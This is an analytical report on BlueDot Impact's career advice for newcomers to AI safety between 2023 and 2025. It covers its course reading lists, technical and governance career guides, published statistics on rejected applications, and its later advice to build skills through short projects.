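# BlueDot Impact's career advice for newcomers to AI safety, 2023 to 2025

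## BlueDot's courses and its first career guides

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It also teaches biosecurity. Jamie Bernardi, one of its co-founders, began running the AI courses in 2021, when they were still reading groups in Cambridge, England. He meant to carry on with research at the same time, but demand grew too quickly. The team founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation, Bernardi later told alumni of St John's College. The AI courses were called AI Safety Fundamentals until BlueDot merged everything into one website.

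BlueDot Impact's timeline lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Its impact report for 2023 lists over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022, more than the timeline's total of 1,300 for 2022 and 2023. The counts are inconsistent unless the 400 leaves out other courses held in 2022.

By late 2023 BlueDot had two AI courses. One was on technical AI safety, which BlueDot then called alignment. It covered research and engineering on methods that make AI systems safe. The other was on AI governance, meaning the policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Students spent about five hours a week on a course for two or three months. BlueDot deliberately kept the workload light because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to already have demanding jobs. Students read the set material,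 did exercises, and met online in small groups called cohorts, where a facilitator guided the discussion. They spent the last few weeks on a project of their own. On its *AI Governance Course* page, AI Safety Fundamentals promised to help students with their next steps after the project, which might mean more work on it, applications for programmes and jobs, or further study.

BlueDot Impact gives career advice partly because of its origins. It grew out of a nonprofit that helped Cambridge students find high-impact careers, according to *AI Safety Specialist*, a job advert it published in 2024. At its launch, BlueDot said it wanted more people working on the world's most pressing problems, and that many who had the skills wanted "additional support to take the career-switching leap". Its impact report for 2023 turns this into a theory of change with three parts: find people who could have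 a large impact, motivate and equip them through the courses, and connect them to opportunities. The last part is essential because, by BlueDot's own measure, the courses have failed if graduates learn a great deal and then go back to what they were doing. BlueDot therefore asked students to plan their next actions and passed the names of promising students to recruiters at partner organisations.

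At the start of 2023, BlueDot's courses sat on a static web page. BlueDot could not tell whether students did the reading, and could not reliably tell whether they came to the sessions. It described the project phase of its February 2023 alignment course as "totally unstructured and not helpful". By the end of the year it had new websites, attendance tracking and, in its own judgement, much better projects. The evidence in BlueDot's report that the courses helped students consists of testimonials. One graduate said they could hold a conversation with governance experts, and another had met a future collaborator. The testimonials do not show whether anyone changed jobs.

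### What the 2023 course asked of students

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 9*, the last taught unit of the 2023 alignment course, covered careers and projects. It began with newcomers' most common complaint, that the young field has plenty of work to do but "few legible opportunities". The unit consisted mainly of two written exercises, due before the cohort met so that students could criticise each other's drafts.

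In the first of the *Unit 9* exercises, students brainstormed three to five roles they might hold in five to ten years. BlueDot suggested starting with the roles that AI safety needs and only then checking which jobs exist, since current vacancies may not match the work that needs doing. Students also listed one to three of their strengths and thought about skills that are both rare and valuable, or pairs of skills that few people combine. In the second exercise, students planned four weeks of projects. They listed every action that might settle a doubt about their career plan, picked the best, gave each a week, and considered what could go wrong. Projects could include learning a skill, writing up a tentative opinion, or running a low-effort test of whether a role suited them.

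The procedure is sensible but general, and would serve a newcomer to public health about as well. Students depended on the reading list for anything specific to AI safety, and the readings were mostly by people outside BlueDot. The three core readings were a long careers guide, a text on the risk that safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities, and a summary of career planning from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

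### The guide to technical careers

The long guide was Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. By mid-2024 BlueDot's website carried it as "Working in AI Alignment". BlueDot's audio edition credits Rogers-Smith, "with minor updates by Adam Jones", who worked at BlueDot. The roles, thresholds and steps described here come from the 2022 original.

Rogers-Smith first warns readers that technical work may not be for them, arguing that great work in governance, security or grant-making probably beats mediocre technical work because a few people account for most of the impact in any of these areas. The description of technical roles that follows is copied almost whole from a careers FAQ by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. It distinguishes empirical researchers, who experiment on existing machine-learning systems, from theoretical researchers,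 who work mainly by argument and proof. It also distinguishes leads, who are valued for choosing good projects, from contributors, who are valued for carrying projects out fast.

| Role | Work | Skills | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead, empirical | Proposes and leads experiments on current systems | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, moderate programming | Not strictly necessary, but most leads have one |
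| Research contributor, empirical ("research engineer" at DeepMind) | Carries out projects that others propose | Strong programming, usually strong machine-learning engineering, moderate research taste | Not necessary |
| Research lead, theoretical | Proposes and leads work that consists mostly of thinking and writing | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste, strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful |
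| Research contributor, theoretical | Rare: in May 2022, only at the Alignment Research Center | See that organisation's hiring post | Not discussed |
| Professor | Leads an agenda, supervises students, teaches | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of AI, moderate technical communication | Necessary |
| Software engineer | Builds tools for very large models, tidies code so that experiments run faster | Strong engineering, already in hand or quick to gain | Not discussed |

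The vague term "research taste" appears repeatedly in the table. A footnote in the Google Docs version of the guide defines it as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing.

Rogers-Smith declines to rank the kinds of research because people in the field disagree, and tells readers to choose by personal fit. Rogers-Smith advises strong software engineers to consider applying for jobs immediately, including, for some of them, jobs that need no machine learning. People who like coding are advised to try empirical research, and people who love theory and have a very strong mathematical background to try theoretical research. Because capable people often misjudge themselves, Rogers-Smith adds external benchmarks, several quoted from employers. DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing research engineer candidates who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper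 in a few hundred hours. A staff member at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, thought anyone able to program a transformer (the design behind modern language models) should already be talking to Redwood. Andy Jones of Anthropic asked whether a candidate could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Rogers-Smith notes that this last test identifies people Anthropic would hire immediately, but not those who could reach that level.

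These markers are the most useful part of the guide because they come from the people doing the hiring, but they also go out of date fastest. All of them date from 2022 or earlier, so a graduate reading them in 2024 could not tell whether hiring standards had changed.

### When to do a PhD

For research leads, a PhD is the default path. The argument, again mostly Shah's, is that a doctorate teaches research skills that are hard to pick up elsewhere. That would explain why people with PhDs fill most lead roles, even where employers do not ask for one. In April 2022, however, Rogers-Smith could name ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding. An engineer can also move gradually into leading research, or go through a residency, a training post at an industrial laboratory. Rogers-Smith thinks a great mentor and a good place to practise matter most, and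 a PhD is the usual way to get both.

People disagree widely about whether a PhD is worth the years it takes. Rogers-Smith attributes most of the disagreement to different views of how well PhDs train the skills that alignment needs, and the rest to different forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, will arrive. If it is five years away, a doctoral student will probably finish too late to contribute, but the delay matters much less if it is fifteen years away.

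The guide then breaks the choice into smaller questions. It says that someone who mainly wants to do engineering should not do a PhD, and that someone who can get a job with better mentoring, or who does badly without structure, deadlines and regular feedback, probably shouldn't either. The case for a PhD is stronger if the topic is relevant to alignment and can be changed later. The case is weaker financially, since an engineer could expect to earn upwards of $100,000 a year. For a decent chance of admission to one of the top twenty programmes, an applicant needs, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper and a place as about third author on a paper at a leading conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Rogers-Smith acknowledges that getting two publications before the fourth year of university takes luck, and that PhDs sometimes make people miserable.

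The advice for people who can't choose between research and engineering is to do research first. Research experience appeals to employers hiring engineers, as long as it isn't too theoretical and is followed by some engineering. Engineering experience helps much less with PhD applications, which depend on publications and reference letters.

### Learning machine learning

The steps for learning are concrete, and nearly the same for leads and contributors:

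1. Learn Python alongside linear algebra, calculus and probability. About a semester of mathematics is enough to go on.
2. Learn deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, from a practical course such as fast.ai plus one standard lecture course.
3. Gain breadth from courses in the main sub-fields, and depth by reading ten or more of the central papers in one of them.
4. Replicate a few foundational papers, publish the code, and perhaps write a blog post about the work.
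5. Read about alignment itself once the basics are in place. Leads need far more of this than contributors.

Rogers-Smith calls the fourth step essential for contributors and says it teaches so well because learners know that the method works and what a good result looks like, so any failure must come from their own code. An easy way to start is to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using existing code. A harder exercise is to write the transformer from scratch, then adjust a model to human preferences. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is a poor first choice. Because a serious replication can take a couple of hundred hours, Rogers-Smith suggests first sending the plan to a lab for comments.

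The advice on theory is much weaker, and Rogers-Smith repeatedly apologizes for not really knowing. The main suggestion is to spend about fifty hours reading on one topic, then about fifty hours trying to say something new about it, to find out whether the work is enjoyable and feels productive. Theory is the riskier choice because the skills transfer less well and are less valued outside the field.

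Rogers-Smith also expected to be wrong in places ("I'll probably be wrong but I might be helpful"). The guide is based on conversations, text borrowed from other writers and employers' statements. It has no figures on what happened to readers who followed its advice. That omission is forgivable in a personal guide from 2022, but it matters more once a school gives the guide to every cohort.

### Skill before credentials

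Richard Ngo's *Careers in Alignment* was a shorter, optional reading in the 2023 unit. BlueDot also released it as audio in January 2025. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, compiled it from an excerpt, a reading list and a page of suggested actions.

The excerpt comes from Adam Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*. Gleave sorts careers by skill, rather than by role as Shah and Rogers-Smith do. The four skills are software engineering, turning a research idea into a working model, directing machine-learning research, and theory. Research engineers are strong at building models and have some software engineering skill. Software engineers can usually learn to build models, though the style of work takes getting used to. Learning to direct research or do theory takes much longer and requires learning from experienced researchers, in a PhD programme or an industrial laboratory. Most industry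 groups Gleave had spoken to slightly preferred another researcher to another engineer, but would rather hire a great engineer than an average researcher.

Ngo's own advice is "When in doubt, prioritize upskilling". *Careers in Alignment* justifies this on the grounds that machine learning and alignment are unusually meritocratic, so skilled people do well even without credentials. Ngo thinks upskilling is worthwhile even if it means less direct impact in the early years, because better researchers do much more valuable work later, provided they do not drift from their original purpose. The suggested actions range from a first programming course, through replicating papers, to internships, residencies and PhDs.

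This conflicts less than it seems to with the guide, whose table lists roles that PhDs mostly fill. Everyone in these texts values the training and cares little about the certificate, and Gleave's excerpt, in Ngo's own document, places that training in PhD programmes and industrial laboratories. The claim about meritocracy is shakier, because Ngo gives no evidence for it and a newcomer without contacts still has to get someone to look at their skills. Rogers-Smith also worried more about drift, in which people spend a couple of years building skills, sometimes inside a laboratory that claims a safety focus, and never move to the work they trained for.

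### Borrowed advice and a borrowed job board

The texts on the list agree on a good deal, but they come from a small circle, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to four, and weaker confirmation than a student might have assumed. Rogers-Smith copied from Shah and Gleave and thanked Ngo and Bernardi for feedback. Ngo excerpted Gleave and listed Rogers-Smith. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review with much the same role types, thanks Gleave and Shah for reviewing it and Rogers-Smith for help. These were well-placed people, and their advice may well have been right.

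The careers page on the AI Safety Fundamentals site worked similarly. *Working in technical AI Safety* introduced a new board of opportunities, which "take[s] inspiration from" the 80,000 Hours job board and sends readers there for a wider range. The team chose entries selectively and urged readers to consider openings outside AI safety that could help them contribute in the long run, and to apply whether or not they had taken the course.

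BlueDot later added material of its own. *Unit 8*, the later version of the alignment careers unit, keeps the careers guide as core reading and Ngo's list as optional reading, but adds guides to choosing and finishing a project.

### Governance

Career guidance for governance lagged behind, though BlueDot had some from early on. In 2022 the AI Safety Fundamentals team published pages on careers in AI strategy research, US policy and European policy. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Career Resources* (2022), the European page, consists of three links and an admission that the team did not yet have expertise on such careers. The US policy page is longer but also mostly links, and its entry on policy master's degrees reads "Under construction".

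Only the strategy research guide tries to do for governance what Rogers-Smith did for technical work. The team defined the job as working out good high-level plans for AI, which other people then turn into detailed policies, argue for and put into effect. It found that no degree was compulsory and had the impression that under half of the researchers had PhDs. Employers wanted a research record and clear writing. Beginners could test themselves through an internship, or start alone by summarising existing work, ideally on one page, and asking junior researchers for comments. The team called its advice "likely flawed and incomplete" because it rested mostly on one person's interpretation of informal conversations and scattered sources.

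These pages were still in use a year later. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a syllabus that a participant posted, covers careers in week eight and lists all three pages, along with an 80,000 Hours article on China and two pieces on what the field needs.

Around that time, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, raised the lack of advice on governance careers. Bernardi agreed, wrote that BlueDot was "currently working on understanding the pipeline for ourselves", and promised to publish more once it had the information. In the meantime, Bernardi recommended another account's posts on US policy careers. The comment has no visible date, but mid-2023 is most likely, given the third-quarter cohort and the comment's mention of another governance course starting within a week.

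The later governance course devoted a full unit, *Unit 8*, to careers. BlueDot Impact set an 80,000 Hours career profile as core reading, along with project ideas and an essay on becoming a policy entrepreneur, and dropped the strategy and US pages from the reading list. In September 2025, it added a line at the top of the old US page directing readers to a better alternative, the website Emerging Tech Policy Careers.

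## Advice on applications: how to state a plan

Anyone could use BlueDot's reading lists online, but newcomers had to apply for a place in a cohort with a facilitator. In 2024 BlueDot published two posts on why applications failed. In both, the most common fault was a vague "path to impact", BlueDot's term for an applicant's account of what they will do after the course and how that would reduce AI risk.

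BlueDot Impact published the first post when it opened applications for its mid-2024 governance course, using data from the previous round. *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* followed a few months later, with figures for the June 2024 round of the alignment course.

| Fault in rejected applications | Governance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague path to impact | 37% | 54% |
| Misunderstood the course's focus | 32% | 35% |
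| Overly complex path to impact | 17% | Under 1% |
| Contradictory goals | 6% | Under 1% |
| Unclear achievements | Not given | 3% |
| No achievements stated | Not given | 2% |
| Other | Not given | 5% |

Four faults account for 92% of the rejected governance applications, and two account for 89% of the rejected alignment applications. BlueDot does not explain why convoluted plans were common among governance applicants but almost absent among alignment applicants.

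According to a footnote in the alignment post, after staff had made all their decisions, BlueDot had a large language model sort the rejected applications into seven categories, including "none of the above", and then checked random samples by hand. The categories came from staff's experience of reading applications. BlueDot does not report how often the checkers disagreed with the model. The percentages add up to about 100, so each application seems to have gone into just one category. An applicant with a weak record and a vague plan could easily have ended up under "vague", which may explain why so few rejections were attributed to ability. The "other" category, which mostly covered people who showed no relevant skills or impressive achievements, made up 5% of rejections.

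BlueDot also says staff did not use the list of mistakes as rejection criteria, so the figures describe the rejected applications but may not explain why they were rejected.

### What a strong answer contains

BlueDot wanted applicants to explain what concrete steps they would take after the course, how the course would help, and how those steps could contribute to AI safety. Both posts illustrate this with invented applications. In the governance post, the vague applicant expects AI to transform society, wants to be at the forefront of using it safely, and hopes to become a leader in their field. One of the strong applicants is an actuary at a large insurance company who wants to move into governance research. The table compares these two applicants.

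| Part of the answer | Vague applicant | Actuary |
|---|---|---|
| Steps after the course | Use the knowledge in their career | Apply for governance roles, such as those seen at GovAI or Epoch |
| How the course helps | Gives a broad understanding of AI governance | Shows where an actuary's skills would be most useful, and widens their network |
| How the steps reduce risk | Better decisions about AI | Better estimates of AI risks, which help people decide what to tackle first |

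Almost anyone could have sent the first version. The actuary also gives evidence of having thought about the change, which BlueDot recommends to people planning a big career move. They had talked to friends in governance research and spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet to estimate how much AI will add to cybersecurity risk over ten years. The vague applicant could not supply such evidence through better wording alone, and would have to do something first.

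Applicants did not need to be certain of their plans, and BlueDot preferred those who were undecided to say so. Another of its strong examples is a master's student in international relations who can't choose between AI policy and climate advocacy, and who says what they would apply for if they chose AI. The contradictory applicant is about to start a graduate job on AI policy at the European Commission but also plans to found a digital forensics company straight after their degree.

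About a third of the rejected applicants had misunderstood what the course was for. The governance course was for people who shape public policy, so a lawyer at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates Google and Meta, was a good fit, but a bank's lawyer who would handle compliance with the EU's AI Act was a poor one. The alignment course was for people developing new safety methods, especially against catastrophic risks. BlueDot turned away engineers who wanted to apply well-known methods to their company's products, though it called that work "incredibly important". It rated a data scientist researching bias in credit models a moderate fit. Such an applicant would probably get in with strong technical skills, but BlueDot favored people working on catastrophic risks because it thought those risks get less attention relative to their size than present harms do.

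Some of this is probably not a mistake. The bank's lawyer may have described their plans well and needed a different course. In that case, rewriting the application would help only if the lawyer also changed the plan.

### Achievements, plain English and length

BlueDot's writing tips make more sense given how quickly people read the applications. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer*, an early 2025 advert for contractors to assess applicants to its five-day courses, estimated two to three minutes per application. A year earlier, staff had spent several days reviewing more than a thousand applications. Adam Jones (2024) explains in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that by then an AI system was scoring applications against set criteria, but people still made each decision.

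Applicants often left out achievements that did not come with a formal qualification. BlueDot suggested mentioning research projects, a personal blog, running a university or professional group, online courses and voluntary work. It preferred one achievement explained in detail to a list of small ones, and wanted enough context to judge each achievement. A reviewer learns little from a module code, a grade on an unfamiliar scale or a paper in an unknown journal, and doing "well" in a debate competition could refer to a school club event or a national final. On the governance course page, AI Safety Fundamentals added that applicants should explain their own part in any shared project and check that strangers can open the link to their CV.

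The alignment post adds a section telling applicants to write in plain English, because many thought that long words and complicated sentences sounded more professional. BlueDot also warned against both one-line answers and padded ones. Applicants to the March 2024 course had found the suggested limit of four sentences per question too tight, so BlueDot raised it to seven.

Some evidence supports the advice on writing. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) reviewed applications from participants who turned out to be strong and found that every application was clear and answered the question. However, this finding is partly circular, because Jones counted people as strong if they had a top-rated application, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Clear communication was an explicit criterion for projects, as Jones acknowledges,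 and probably helped with the application rating too.

### The career advice inside the posts

BlueDot's clearest career advice is to try going into AI governance "earlier rather than later", and to learn missing skills afterwards if they turn out to matter. Its example is an invented student who plans a master's and perhaps a PhD in environmental policy, several years in investment banking, a start-up selling developer tools, and finally founding a body that audits AI models. BlueDot did accept unusual routes if it could see a small chance of enormous success or a high chance of moderate success. The problem with the student's plan is its many stages. If each of five stages had a 60% chance of leading to the next, the whole plan would have about an 8% chance of working.

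BlueDot gives no data on whether people who enter governance early do better, and the actuary in its own example is an attractive candidate because of years spent in insurance. The advice is more convincing as a warning against planning new detours than as a reason to regret old ones. It also differs from Ngo's advice to prioritise upskilling when in doubt. Ngo, though, meant skills that alignment work uses directly, and investment banking has little in common with auditing AI models.

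Two smaller steps recur in the strong examples: a quick test of fit, like the actuary's afternoon with a spreadsheet, and talking to people who know the work. In the alignment post, a product manager at a health technology start-up sees that the AI Safety Institute is hiring and speaks to a recruiter, who suggests learning about AI safety first. BlueDot later built an exercise around these steps called *Personal Theory of Impact*, a self-paced project on its website in 2026 that takes at least 20 hours over two weeks. Participants write one or two pages on what they would spend six months working on and why, and keep a log of whom they spoke to and what they tried.

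The invented applicants also show which destinations BlueDot had in mind. In governance they name:

- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation
- Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI
- TechCongress, a fellowship that places people with technical backgrounds in the US Congress
- the Horizon fellowship, which prepares people for US technology policy jobs
- think tanks, congressional staff jobs and PhD programmes

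The alignment examples include plans to join the AI Safety Institute (a government body), AI companies and PhD programmes. These are sensible targets, but the posts include no estimate of how many people each one takes. Two of the applicants already work at Google and its laboratory DeepMind.

### How much a better application helps

The percentages cover only rejected applicants, so they can't show how much an applicant gains by fixing a fault. Suppose BlueDot rejected 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 54% of those rejected, or 378 people, had vague plans. If 54% of the 300 accepted applicants also had vague plans, BlueDot would have rejected 70% of applicants with vague plans and 70% of everyone else, so vagueness would have made no difference. If only 30 of the accepted applicants had vague plans, BlueDot would have rejected 93% of applicants with vague plans and 54% of the rest. The published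 figure would be 54% in both cases, and BlueDot gave no matching figure for accepted applicants.

BlueDot accepted some applicants with vague plans. It rated applications from "strong no" to "strong yes", usually accepted those rated "weak yes" or better, and also took some rated "neutral". In the March 2024 round, 20% of the participants who did well by Jones's measures had been rated "neutral". Jones found that the main problem with their applications was a vague path to impact. "Neutral" applicants made up 25% of all participants, so the rating did slightly predict who would do well.

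The number of facilitators usually limited how many people BlueDot could accept. An applicant who follows the advice may get a place ahead of someone who doesn't, but if everyone follows it, BlueDot still has to reject just as many people.

Jones also tested whether the ratings predicted what people did on the course. Facilitators recommended 11% of the "strong yes" group as particularly promising, compared with 5% of the others (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25). The differences in high-quality projects and high engagement were not significant. In the "strong yes" group, 14% submitted high-quality projects and 28% were highly engaged, which Jones defined as missing at most one session. Among the others, the figures were 12% and 30%.

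This is weak support for the ratings. With three independent comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that at least one falls below the usual 5% threshold by luck. Facilitators may also have been responding to the same confidence and fluency that impressed the people reading applications. On the other hand, Jones compared only people who had already been accepted, so the results are little help in judging whether BlueDot was right to prefer them to the people it rejected. A rating can screen out poor applicants even if it fails to separate good ones from very good ones.

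Jones had another explanation for the flat results, based on interviews with participants. "Strong yes" participants were often keener but also busier, and some senior people saw no need for a course project because they already did similar work in their jobs. If this explanation is right, neither projects nor attendance is a very good measure of who will go on to reduce AI risk.

BlueDot thought it had probably rejected good people. Jones checked a few rejected applicants, and judging by their LinkedIn profiles, some were now seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded. Jones concluded that the process found some strong participants but did not predict projects or engagement well. For the next round, Jones planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases, start prioritising PhD students, and keep favouring professionals over undergraduates, a preference that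 undergraduates could do little about by writing a better application.

Acceptance rates varied widely depending on where applicants had heard about the course. Jones reports that BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI risk, and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 14% of those from LinkedIn adverts. Staff did not take the source into account. Jones suspected that the first two groups were more likely to share BlueDot's view of AI safety and to have thought about their path to impact. A good answer on the form may therefore partly reflect time spent around the field. If so, BlueDot's posts are most useful to outsiders, who have no other way of knowing what a good answer looks like.

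After applicants told BlueDot that they were guessing at what it wanted, the organisation rewrote its application form and added guidance. According to Jones, this seemed to help in June 2024, though applications were "still far from perfect". Jones had hoped that the June round would show whether the new form selected people better. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) later reported more and better projects but did not compare them with application ratings. BlueDot had also changed the project phase, so the improvement may not have come from the new form.

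### From course applications to job applications

All of this advice is about getting into a course, so the 92% figure does not explain why people fail to get jobs in AI governance. Course providers want to know what applicants will do with the training, while employers mainly care whether a candidate can do the work.

Some of this advice matches what Jacob, an organiser of Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, learned from more than 700 applications in 2026. Most unsuccessful applications came from people who had not absorbed the field's priorities, and the organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Jacob also valued clear next steps and signs of commitment that required sacrifice, such as taking time off work to study. This is useful support from outside BlueDot, but it is not fully independent,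 because Lateral Workshop is also a training programme and its organisers read the same websites.

Jacob also warned against guessing at the "correct" answer, and found that applications written by language models consistently did worse. Once everyone knows from published advice that a plan should name an organisation and a next step, naming them proves less. BlueDot's standards also rose. In 2024 it counted the international relations student, who planned to apply to two fellowships and some think tanks, as a strong applicant. In April 2026 it told applicants to its Frontier AI Governance course that a plan had to be more specific than "apply for fellowships", which it saw dozens of times each round. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, Ang (2026) asked for people who were already applying for roles, writing, building things or talking to people in the field.

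Fellowships resemble BlueDot's courses most closely, since they also invest in people for what they might do later. TechCongress asks applicants why they want to work in Congress, which issues they care about and how they would use the experience in their careers. Someone who had worked through BlueDot's three questions would have most of an answer ready. Clear writing is even more transferable to fellowship applications. The selectors for GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* were particularly interested in strong reasoning and clear, concise writing, and did not require specific qualifications.

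But a written plan is only the start of selection at these organisations. Candidates for GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* send a written application and may then take a reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who get further do a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. MATS, a paid research programme with mentors, requires even more. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application. The general form took four hours, and the rest went on applications to particular research streams, a coding test and a work test.

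## Upskilling through a short project

BlueDot later advised technical graduates to do a small piece of safety work, publish it, and study only what the work turned out to require. Rogers-Smith's guide had instead placed replicating papers after three stages of study.

The advice is spread over three undated posts. BlueDot Impact does not list them among its blog posts since 26 April 2026, so they are probably older than that. One mentions a paper on the length of software tasks AI can complete, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published in March 2025. That post therefore probably dates from between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and may have been written after the 2023–2025 period. Two of the three posts are now the opening readings in *Unit 1* of a BlueDot Impact project course called a sprint.

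### Who should do a project

BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* is for graduates of its Technical AI Safety course, who have already spent 30 hours learning about safety techniques. The short answer is "probably yes if you can code". The longer answer depends on the reader's situation, and works as a series of questions:

1. Can you finish a simple coding project alone? You need to be able to read and review code, write basic functions and loops, and find your own way out when you get stuck. You don't need professional experience. If you can't do this yet, learn it first.
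2. Are you considering a project only because you think technical work is the one way to contribute? If so, look for work that uses the expertise you have, especially if you are several years into a career.
3. Do you already have a strong portfolio or strong technical skills? If so, apply for jobs now and do a project later.
4. Are employers turning you down, are you undecided about how to contribute, or are you still building technical skills? In any of these cases, do a project.

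A short project gives rejected candidates something to show employers and practice for technical interviews. It lets undecided people quickly test whether they like the work, which BlueDot tells them to try "before you devote time to upskilling". Beginners learn faster because they have to concentrate on the skills a real task requires. An undecided person who gives up after ten hours has still learned that they dislike the work, but a rejected candidate who gives up at that point has nothing to put in an application.

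This departs less from Ngo's advice to prioritise upskilling than it first appears to. BlueDot still wants people to build skills, and it sets a minimum level of coding before they begin, but it discourages general study by people who have never tried the work.

BlueDot Impact bases its case for projects as a way to get hired on conversations with hiring managers in government, nonprofits and frontier AI companies. It reports that they all called an excellent project one of the strongest hiring signals, meaning evidence that leads an employer to expect good work. BlueDot doesn't name the managers or say how many it spoke to. It adds that most AI safety organisations are "not credentialist", so a project helps people without years of experience compete, and it cites the large number of research fellowships, such as MATS, as a consequence of this openness. But a place on a selective fellowship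 is a kind of credential, so the number of fellowships could equally mean that employers want credentials.

The third question is the hardest to answer. Hiring managers and researchers told BlueDot that people often underestimate their own experience or overestimate what a role requires, so some readers who decide they need a project should be applying instead. BlueDot reports that employers don't penalise people for reapplying, and that candidates who explain what has changed since last time may even make a better impression. But applications take time, so misjudging whether to apply still matters. One unsuccessful MATS application took yeedrag 22 hours, nearly enough time for one of BlueDot's short projects.

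### Three kinds of work for software engineers

BlueDot Impact advises experienced software engineers to start applying for jobs immediately, and to ask organisations that have not advertised one where engineering is holding them back. It describes three ways to contribute, which differ mainly in how much machine learning they require.

Engineers who help scale research need to learn the least. They might take an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and make it run on millions, or replace a researcher's notebook that takes days with a pipeline that finishes in hours. They can also keep evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do, from failing overnight because of a brief network fault. They need the basics of machine learning, but BlueDot thinks they can usually learn the rest by asking researchers good questions.

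Engineers can also build tools for researchers. Existing examples include Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, and TransformerLens, which lets researchers examine what happens inside a model without writing all the code themselves. BlueDot advises engineers to treat researchers as customers by replicating one of their papers to see how they work, asking what slows them down, and finding out why some of them avoid the existing tools. This is probably the best use of an engineer's previous career, because engineers are normally expected to write documentation and software that keeps working after updates, and research code often fails to meet those standards.

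The third option is to do research directly. An engineer with a basic understanding of AI systems could check whether a safety technique that works on one model also works on another, or repeat METR's study of task lengths using offensive hacking tasks. Designing new training methods or leading a research direction requires far more knowledge of machine learning. BlueDot keeps the older guide's distinction between people who propose experiments and people who implement them, but warns that organisations divide the work differently under the same job titles.

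Like Rogers-Smith before it, BlueDot tells strong engineers to consider applying at once, but it expects less of those who don't yet get a job. It says they need not spend hundreds of hours on machine learning and can learn just enough for one paper or question. The post's writer admits to being an outsider to both engineering and safety research, and thanks seven people for comments. Readers can easily check the advice on what engineers can do against the tools themselves, but BlueDot gives no numbers for its harder-to-check claim that many organisations want engineers for jobs they have not posted.

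### A project in one week

The third post is a guide to finishing a first project in under a week. BlueDot Impact tells engineers to set aside 20 to 40 hours, in blocks of two to four hours, and to find someone to work with or report to. They then choose one of three projects:

- Fix two to five beginner-level issues in an open-source safety tool.
- Reproduce one interesting finding from a paper and add a small change.
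- Take a paper with published code, try to run it, and repair whatever is broken or painful, so that the next person can use it easily.

For the second option, BlueDot advises against trying hard to be original, since good research taste takes months to develop. It suggests looking for the quickest sign that an idea is worth pursuing, perhaps by typing a few prompts into a model, before running many tests. These projects are much smaller than those in Rogers-Smith's guide, where a serious replication could take a couple of hundred hours. To stay near 20 hours, it helps to pick a paper whose code and data are available.

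BlueDot advises spending at least one full day on the write-up. It says the biggest mistake people make is treating the write-up as an afterthought, because unread work changes nothing and employers use the text to judge how well a candidate understands the project. It also suggests dividing writing time according to how much total reading each version will get, so a widely shared social media thread deserves as much effort as the detailed post.

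Here is how a 30-hour replication might look. The eight hours for writing are BlueDot's full day, and the other figures are only illustrative.

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Choose a paper and one finding | 3 |
| Get the published code running | 5 |
| Reproduce the finding | 6 |
| Change one thing and run it again | 5 |
| Reserve for bugs | 3 |
| Write and share the results | 8 |

This leaves 22 hours for the project itself. With a total of 20 hours, only 12 would remain. Fitting 30 hours into a week is also difficult for anyone with a full-time job, because working three hours every weekday evening still leaves 15 hours for the weekend. Anthony Duong, BlueDot's example of someone who fixed issues in TransformerLens, spent a few weekends on it.

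The time needed to choose a paper, the first item in the budget, is the least certain. A reader of the guide objected that a paper for the repair option must be reproducible but still leave something to fix, and that people have to read and understand each candidate to find out whether it qualifies. If each paper took two hours to assess and the fourth was the first suitable one, choosing would take eight hours and leave 14 for everything else before the write-up. The reader asked for a list of suitable code, which would solve most of the problem. Until one exists, fixing listed issues in a tool is a safer first project, since the maintainers have already said what needs doing.

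How much a short project helps with hiring depends on its quality. According to BlueDot Impact, several hiring managers had offered candidates a job, or moved them through selection faster, because of an excellent project. Those candidates may have been unusually good already, and their cases are weak evidence about the effect of an average project. BlueDot's figures from 2024 roughly indicate how often participants did good work in a similar amount of time.

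### Projects on the 2024 courses

The alignment course that began in June 2024 ended with a project of about 20 hours. Jones reports that 50% of participants submitted one, up from 36% on the March 2024 course and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, up from 42% in March. The share of all participants who produced a high-quality project therefore rose from 15% to 28%. About half of that gain came from more people submitting and half from better ratings, since the extra submissions alone would have raised the share to 21%.

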